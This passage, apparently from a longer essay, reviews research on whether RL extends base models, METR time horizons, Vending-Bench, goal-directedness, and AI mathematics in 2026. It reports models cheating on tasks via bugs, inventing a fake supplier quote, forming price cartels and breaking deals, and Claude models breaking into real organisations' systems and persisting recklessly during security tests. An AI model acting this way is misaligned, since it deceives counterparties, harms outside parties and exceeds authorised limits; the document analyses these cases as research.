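*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with ProRL, reports a much larger test of the two models, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, the ProRL model succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the original in 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and the original 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model scored 30% and the original 40%.

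Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the original never solved and failed on 175 that the original solved. Some of these changes must be chance, because a model that solves a question about once in 10,000 attempts may or may not solve it in a test of that size. But chance alone does not easily explain why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

The larger test didn't remove every gain. On three kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts shown. Wu and colleagues also found more new successes in a weaker model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, which after RL solved 83 questions it hadn't solved before but failed 104 it had. A model that already solves nearly everything with enough attempts has little room to improve on this measure, so studies of strong models on familiar tests may make RL look more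 limited than it is. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training tasks come in a suitable order.

### Twenty steps in a row

An example from the discussion of Byrnes's essay shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 10⁻²⁰, so it scores zero in any real test. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time.

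One could say that RL created a new ability, since no practical number of attempts would have solved the whole problem before. One could also say that the model already knew every step, and that RL only made it more reliable. Byrnes takes the second view, because he doesn't think that raising a step's probability from 10% to 95% deserves to be called a new solution pathway.

Counting bits of selection doesn't settle the question either. RL contributes about 65 bits here, far more than the 10 in the earlier example, but a random network is also much less likely to produce a longer answer. If each step requires 20 particular tokens, imitation contributes about 6,600 bits, and RL's share of the total falls to 1%.

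Success on whole problems seems to be a better measure of what a model can do than success on single steps, because a person who needs a 20-step proof can't use a model that gets each step right only one time in ten. The steps matter more for predicting how the model will solve a problem. If RL only makes familiar steps more reliable, people should be able to recognise those steps, even in a solution that no one has written before.

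### Drawing more out of a base model

If RL mostly makes good answers more likely, some other method might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to do this with the base model's own probabilities. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability p of each complete answer to a power and rescales:

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

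Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, whereas low-temperature sampling sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts with "Let" and splits evenly between two endings, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 30%. Low-temperature sampling with the same power chooses "Let", the more common opening, about 84% of the time. Power sampling chooses "First" about 61% of the time because it leads to the most likely complete answer.

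Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. A formula then determines whether to keep the new version, based mostly on which version has the higher probability under the model. The model repeats this ten times per block, with no feedback on whether an answer is correct.

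| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the improvement from RL, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens. Lowering the temperature alone achieved 67% of that improvement. The RL models had trained only on mathematics, so the coding scores don't measure what RL on code could do. One of them, based on Phi-3.5-mini, got worse at coding, falling from 21.3% to 13.4%. *Power-SMC* (2026) later reached similar accuracy with a method 7 to 40 times faster.

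*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) is much less favourable to the idea. It tested power sampling on newer Qwen3 models and on Llama 3.2. On MATH500, power sampling achieved only 18% to 27% of the improvement from RL. Part of the difference arises because the baseline, ordinary sampling, already used a fairly low temperature. But on harder problems from the AIME competitions, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, and more of its answers ended in repetition or without a result.

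The researchers then combined outputs from a base model and its RL version. At each position, both models read the same text and predicted the most likely next token. Where the predictions matched, the base model generated the next token as usual. Where they differed, the researchers used the RL model's choice. The predictions differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens in an answer of average length. On 120 AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter base model solved 10.0% per attempt, the RL model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%.

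The base model wrote 96% of the tokens in the mixture's answers, but the other 4% produced about 90% of the improvement. Those tokens also changed the text that followed them. The mixture's answers were nearly twice as long as those the base model wrote alone.

The RL model usually began with "Alright", and when the researchers made the base model start with this word, it gained a surprising 35% of the improvement. Later choices mattered more, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its success rate fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. RL had taught the model when to stop and check, along with many small changes of wording.

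Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with many attempts, in a separate run:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The results in the first two columns match those of Yue and colleagues, since the RL model's lead is gone by 256 attempts. The mixture did better than the RL model at that point, so the higher accuracy did not require a narrower range of answers. The mixture's lead over the base model was less certain, because the range of error included zero. The mixture is useful for studying RL, but it has to run both models for every token, which makes it inefficient for anything else.

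### Knowing when to use a familiar move

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the same distinction inside the network. A model solving a problem can carry on, check a result, go back, or set a smaller goal. The researchers used small auxiliary networks to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of move, then found a direction in the base model's activations for each kind that makes the base model perform it.

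Finally, the researchers combined the two models. The base model wrote the answer. When the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the researchers used the reasoning model's activations to decide which move to make, and pushed the base model toward it. For four models trained with RL alone, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model on three sets of maths problems, even though the push affected only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate R1's reasoning, the same method closed only 11% of the gap.

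Tests on two of the RL models showed that both the choice of moves and the learned directions mattered. When the researchers chose the moves at random, they closed 20% to 28% of the gap. When they replaced the learned directions with random ones, the base model did worse than it had with no help. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, whereas imitating another model's reasoning teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their method may simply be worse at capturing what the imitating models learned.

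This conclusion may hold less well for larger models. On the two harder sets of problems, the method closed 95% or more of the gap for the smallest RL model, which had half a billion parameters, but only 49% to 60% for the models with 7 and 32 billion. Larger models may learn something from RL that a dozen or so familiar moves can't capture. The method also relies on the reasoning model itself, because the researchers used that model's tokens to find the directions and its activations to choose among them.

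All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the models date from 2024 or 2025. The models' RL mostly rewarded single answers to maths, coding or puzzle questions, while companies now also train models on long tasks with tools. Byrnes treats the work by Venhoff and colleagues as a good default picture, but not a permanent truth. A commenter under his essay guessed that it was accurate for early reasoning models and explains less as companies do more RL.

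## Do today's models pursue goals through long tasks?

People now give models a goal and leave them to work for hours. A model that keeps choosing useful steps, recovers from setbacks and reaches the intended result is behaving like an agent that pursues outcomes, even if its behavior comes from habits copied from people.

### How long a task can models finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. For most tasks it pays skilled professionals to try them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Each model makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

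$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. For example, if h is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

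The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

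METR's typical long task is also more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only given what the model has already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. A long horizon therefore requires a model to keep working towards one result and to use what it learns along the way.

| Model | METR's result published | 50% time horizon |
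|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that guess was much too low. The newest figure comes from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported that figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

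The longest time horizons are the least certain. METR warned that its earlier set of tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR (2026) enlarged that set to 228 tasks, including 31 that took eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates.

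The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if those estimates were all wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

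Another problem is that METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting bugs or breaking the rules of a task.

### Real work is harder

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research work for its own staff without human help. For work that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. For work that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

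These rates are much lower than METR's horizons would suggest. A model with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 1 should complete 93% of three-hour tasks. Faisal describes a similar comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who put the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher.

METR gives several reasons to expect models to do worse at real jobs than on its tests. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project. It measures the length of a task by how long it takes people new to the work, who are slower than the employees who normally do it. Models also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

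Models struggle most when they must work out for themselves what counts as success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, did reach "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information on an open-ended research task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

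Models can now pursue a well-defined goal through work that would take a person days. They are much less reliable when the goal is vague and they have to make it specific, which is a large part of what planning agents would need to do outside a test.

### A year of selling snacks

A model running a business has a definite goal, to make money, but could lose track of it over hundreds of days. In 2025, the company Andon Labs built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run can last more than 20 million tokens.

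*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot their orders. Others got into "meltdown" loops, writing about unrelated matters, and rarely recovered. The failures weren't clearly connected to when a model's context window filled up, so running out of memory probably didn't cause them.

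The second version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a full simulated year and is harder, with additions that Epoch AI says include hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with $15,515 (± $1,074), followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (± $2,094) and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619.

The leading models can evidently keep a business going for a simulated year, which early models often couldn't. They are still far from running it well. Andon Labs worked out that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, four times Astra's balance.

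Some of the ways today's models make money in simulations look strongly outcome-directed. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model also invented a cheaper rival quote when negotiating with a supplier, and in other business simulations it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest where GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

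Making a customer dependent benefits a seller only later, so trying to do it is better evidence of acting for a future result than stocking popular drinks. But business books and court reports describe many such schemes, so a model could be imitating a ruthless trader without comparing the likely results of different plans. Researchers could test for this by changing the rules so that the familiar scheme loses money, then seeing how soon the model drops it.

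### Measuring effort apart from skill

A low score can mean that a model lacked the ability to do better, or that it had the ability and didn't use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two. It treats goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it. The idea can be written as a ratio:

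$$GD = \frac{S_{\text{actual}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{possible}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

S_actual is the model's score on the whole task, and S_random is the score from acting at random. S_possible is the score the model should get if it fully used its abilities, which the researchers test separately on smaller tasks.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from a few blocks, using a ruler that gives a slightly different reading each time. Separate tests show that it can measure a block accurately by averaging several readings, pick the tallest blocks from a list, and stack them. With these abilities, it should build a tower of 80 centimetres. Random choices would give 50, and the model's tower reaches 65. It has achieved 15 of the possible 30 centimetres of improvement over chance, so its goal-directedness is 0.5. Perhaps it measured each block only once, although it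 could have averaged several readings.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. Most models were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. Prompts that urged the models to try harder had only a moderate effect.

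This result is useful because we would expect an agent that cared strongly about an outcome to take the extra readings. But combining several abilities may be a separate skill. If a model can measure, choose and stack, but loses track when it has to do all three, its lack of skill will look like a lack of effort in the ratio. The models also date from early 2025, before most of the improvement in the time horizons METR has measured.

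*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to distinguish inability from lack of a goal. It studied a model moving through a grid towards a target. The study first tested the model's basic abilities, then altered the grids without making them harder or easier, and added intermediate goals. The model coped with both changes, as an agent with a stable goal should, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it. The study also probed the model's activations for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned, though probes alone can't show that the model uses that information.

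### Consistent mistakes and random ones

If a capable model pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should push in one direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern by giving a model the same problem many times and splitting its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

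Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 100:

| Model's answers, equally often | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when they controlled for task difficulty. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

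In one experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less of both kinds of error, but bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (inconsistent error), so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error.

The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This fits an idea one of them proposed in 2023, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. If the researchers are right, a model that goes wrong late in a long task is more likely to do something that serves no purpose than to carry out a plan of its own.

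The measure can mislead, though, because incoherence is a share of the error and can rise even as a model improves. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 80% of its runs, and each run scores 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16, so the model is 20% incoherent. If further training lowers the rate to 30%, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so incoherence rises to 70%, but the model's goals haven't necessarily become more muddled. This problem matters most when comparing small models with large ones. It is less likely to explain the effect of long reasoning, because if longer runs fail more often, the same arithmetic would make them look more coherent.

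A wrong answer to an exam question also shows very little about goals. A model that picks B on one attempt and D on the next is unsure of the answer, as a student with a single fixed goal might be. An agent can also vary its steps while keeping the same goal, like a burglar who tries a different window each night. So the study is good evidence that models become less reliable over long stretches of work, and weaker evidence that they would lack a consistent goal once they were reliable.

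Developers can also reduce random errors more easily than consistent ones. Averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging helps with answers, which a program can compare before anyone uses them, but not with actions that can't be undone.

### Reckless persistence

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were looking for secret information hidden on a practice machine. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but an error in the setup left them connected. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so they are also examples of models working on one task for a long time.

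In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that everything around them was simulated. After more tests, it concluded that the models were misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and they recklessly kept working on the task even where this could do harm.

Following instructions too literally could explain part of this. The prompts gave a target and said that the internet was unavailable, but they didn't say which systems were off limits. According to Anthropic's earlier account, the exercise also didn't prescribe a method. A model that took its instructions at face value could conclude that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 came close to this when it recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it.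 When Anthropic reran parts of the task with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The explanation fits Claude Mythos 5 less well. When Anthropic reran its task from various points and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. At several points in the original run, it had noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. It also kept finding new ways around obstacles. We would expect this from a system that chooses actions that advance the task and gives little weight to anything else. But the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, so it didn't put the task above everything.

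Anthropic also found that when separate copies of Mythos 5 read the results of its actions one at a time, without the earlier text, they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Anthropic takes this as evidence of biased reasoning. But a text predictor that has already written many times that it is in a simulation may simply keep saying so, treating its own earlier statements as evidence. That would be the same error as in the game with two boxes, and it doesn't require a desire to finish the task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true. One test would be to give the model a run full of statements that its surroundings were simulated, but in which stopping would complete the task sooner. If the model were only continuing its text, it should still call its surroundings simulated. If it were interpreting the evidence to suit its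 goal, it should become more likely to recognise that they were real.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack as soon as it identified its surroundings as real. But when Anthropic reran the task from earlier points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. A single run can therefore be a poor guide to how a model tends to behave.

More capable models don't always show more persistence of this kind. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These are companies' tests of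 their own models, and Anthropic warns that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world. But the results suggest that developers can train a model to finish harder tasks without making it more willing to overstep its limits.

### A given goal and a goal of one's own

Most of the evidence about long tasks concerns goals that people gave the models. METR supplies the tasks, Andon Labs has the models run a business, and Anthropic asked for the hidden information. A taxi driver has a goal of this kind. He may be determined to reach the station, know every detour and run red lights to get there, but he wants to go there only because a passenger asked, and the next passenger will name another place.

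Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempts to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it had tried to abandon the exercise and couldn't. A model with its own lasting goal of breaking into computers would have had little reason to try to stop.

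The absence of such signs is limited evidence, because a model working on an assigned task has few chances to show any other goals it might have. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, but for signs of internet access, not private goals. To find a lasting goal, researchers would have to look for results that a model keeps bringing about under many different instructions, including some that require it to give something up to do so.

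A model could also have a lasting tendency to finish whatever it starts. It would then pursue an outcome within each task, but that outcome would change from one prompt to the next. Similarly, a taxi driver who runs red lights for every passenger has no destination of his own, but he consistently drives dangerously. Mythos 5's behaviour fits this kind of tendency better than a hidden aim.

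## Can these models learn and invent beyond their training data?

People learn things over a twenty-year career that no school taught them, and a few invent things that nobody knew before. Continual learning means gaining lasting new knowledge and skills after the original training ends. Most language models lack it because developers freeze their weights before release. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model won't remember today's discussion in your next conversation unless it writes itself notes.

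An agent can only plan with ideas it has. If models can't acquire new ideas, they may be able to finish long tasks of a familiar kind but be unable to plan for a new kind of problem. Byrnes thinks models have this limit, and that neither imitation nor RL can teach a frozen model to learn the way people do.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, an RL program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout from scratch. Suppose developers record the program improving over a million steps and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each move. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. The Q-network might discover strategies far better than any in the recordings if it kept running for another ten million moves. Byrnes doesn't expect the frozen transformer to do so.

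His reason is that the example contains two learning processes. One trained the transformer, and it ended when the developers froze the weights. The other belongs to the Q-network, which stores what it learns in its own weights w and changes them after each experience e:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \Delta(w_k, e_k)$$

To imitate this process, the transformer would have to keep a working copy of w in its activations and update it millions of times, with each update depending on the one before. Byrnes accepts that activations can imitate a few updates, and that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could imitate the whole process, because it would search every possible program and find the Q-network's learning rule. But a real transformer can only run computations that fit in its layers.

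Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But Byrnes doesn't think it can imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the training data.

Researchers have tried to copy learners in this way, using a method called "algorithm distillation". A commenter pointed Byrnes to a paper with a graph in which the student's score rose much faster than its teacher's. Byrnes replied that the student had probably seen the teacher's later, better play. Similarly, if you watch a friend take an hour to beat a video game boss, you might then beat it in five minutes because you have learned about the boss, without having learned how to learn. The commenter agreed that the graph didn't show what he had thought.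 Byrnes suggested a cleaner test in which the recordings are cut off while the teacher is still improving, to see whether the student goes on to beat everything in them. He had not found such a result in the papers he read.

Simple learning methods are easier to imitate. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 steps of UCB, the exploration method from Schmied and colleagues' button experiments, and reported that the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. But UCB only has to keep a count and an average for each button, which easily fits in a network's activations. Learning a new field of science also requires new concepts.

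### Textbooks without the background

Byrnes often uses a thought experiment to show why concepts matter. Developers remove everything about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and everything that builds on it from the training data, then train a language model from scratch. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer directly.

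Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. Most sentences in such a book connect unfamiliar ideas to each other, so they make no sense to a reader who knows none of those ideas. A human student's brain would change over weeks or months of reading until the sentences began to make sense. Byrnes thinks the model would do no better with the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing matrices.

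Nobody has run this experiment, and the result might be hard to interpret. Removing everything that builds on linear algebra from the training data would remove most of modern physics, statistics and machine learning. The model could then fail because its training data left out too much other knowledge. A smaller and more isolated subject would make a fairer test.

Byrnes also offers indirect evidence. Companies spend billions on pretraining data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models often fail in unusual private codebases with many interlocking parts. This evidence fits his theory, but the codebase failures have other explanations, such as instructions that omit what every employee knows. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is less pessimistic than Byrnes but identifies a similar weakness. It considers language models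 weakest at cumulative learning, as when a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may then understand the earlier ones better.

One commenter worried that ten years ago the same argument would have ruled out models doing eight hours of expert programming, since a programmer has to learn an unfamiliar codebase to do it. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do this work by combining things they already knew, so it doesn't require learning in his sense.

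That may be true, but it makes Byrnes's theory harder to test. If every success is classed as a new combination of old ideas, no success can be evidence against the theory. Testing it requires an independent way to tell a new concept from a new combination, and Byrnes gives examples but no exact rule.

### Can notes replace new weights?

The longest exchange under Byrnes's post concerns notes. Models already write out their reasoning, and a commenter argued that this could let them learn without changing their weights. The disagreement depends on how information moves through a transformer. At layer ℓ, the activations h for the token at position t are

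$$h_t^{\ell} = f_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \ldots, h_t^{\ell-1}\right)$$

where f_ℓ is that layer's fixed computation. Each layer reads only the layer below it, at the same position and earlier ones. Whatever layer 7 works out at the 12th token can't reach layer 4 at the 72nd. So a network with 100 layers can carry out a chain of only about 100 steps in which each depends on the last, however long the text is.

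Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a network needs ten layers to understand a new concept once it understands the concepts it builds on. If a subject has 15 new concepts, each building on the one before, a 100-layer network runs out of layers after the tenth concept. A model trained on the subject doesn't have this problem, because its weights let the first few layers recognise a word like "eigenvector".

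A model can get around this limit by writing. The top layer determines the next token, which then enters the network at the bottom, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 100,000 steps. But a single token carries very little information, so most of what the top layers computed never gets back to the bottom.

The commenter thought the tokens could carry enough information. A model that has worked out what a matrix is can write a clear explanation of it. As the early layers process the end of that explanation, they can form a compact representation of the idea. The program running the model stores these activations, so the model can use them when processing every later token. In the example, the model could then start on the eleventh concept in its early layers, with the stored activations serving the same purpose as updated weights.

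Byrnes replied that the textbooks already contain explanations like this, and the model's notes only make the textbook longer. If no explanation lets the network understand eigenvectors in a single pass, the model can't write one that does. It reads its own notes "with fresh eyes" each time. A student's notes help her because she was changing while she wrote them. If she could send them back in time to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

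The commenter answered that RL could teach a model to write notes suited to its own early layers. The model could write several explanations of the same idea, notice when one wasn't helping, and try another. He agreed that current models are bad at this and that RL would be an inefficient way to teach it, but said that people were also slow and inefficient when they invented linear algebra.

Both accept the limit on a single pass, and Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle follow any program step by step in writing without understanding it. They disagree about whether a short text can make an unfamiliar concept usable within a few layers. In Xu and colleagues' road puzzles, writing out the steps helped the models a lot, but each step was a simple look-up that they already knew how to do.

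The depth limit also comes from the transformer, not from imitation. Training a transformer with RL doesn't add layers, and a recurrent network that learns by imitation can keep updating its activations for as long as it runs. Byrnes agrees that a recurrent network with a billion activations could in principle imitate a learner with a billion weights, but doubts that anyone could train it to do so or that it would be practical to run.

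### A thousand years in a sealed box

In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position started from almost nothing and invented writing, science and industry, with no outside source of training data. Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them could not do the same.

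If the linear-algebra argument is right, the models can't just keep the textbooks for their new sciences in their prompts, so their weights have to change. Something then has to determine which new ideas go into them. If the models keep whatever seems right to them, Byrnes expects their errors to build up until the whole system goes wrong. He concludes that the selection has to depend on consequences. Over the centuries, that selection would shape the models more and more, and their original training on human text would matter less.

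A commenter objected that a perfect imitation of people would invent writing, because people did. On this view, the box shows that today's models imitate people imperfectly, but not that imitation itself has a limit. He also wondered whether intelligent adults who could read and write but forgot everything after an hour might still invent a great deal, by taking obsessive notes and finding better and better ways to organise them. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that language models have no counterpart to the way people keep learning over long periods.

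Byrnes's point about selection seems stronger than his point about storage. Any group that builds on its own ideas for centuries needs a test for rejecting the bad ones. But for models, that test doesn't have to come from their own goals. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, rejects an invalid proof whatever its author wants. Byrnes notes that people did mathematics for centuries without such a program, so their success can't have depended on one. Still, models in a box with Lean could produce a great deal of reliable mathematics.

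### Mathematics in 2026

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May 2026, the first time a language model had solved a fairly famous open problem. More results followed quickly, and they are the best evidence so far of what models can do beyond their training data.

In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved something new about a related problem. It offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product and describes it as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The mathematician James Maynard went further in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, saying that the work seemed to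 supply a real new idea.

In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can predict infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. The proof is correct either way, but because of the dispute it is weak evidence that the model thought of the approach itself.

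On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

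Later that month, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a simple known family, lie on one line. If so, the number of primes below x stays within about √x log x of a well-known estimate. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all four of Rubinstein's checks on the proof's 175,187 files finished without errors.

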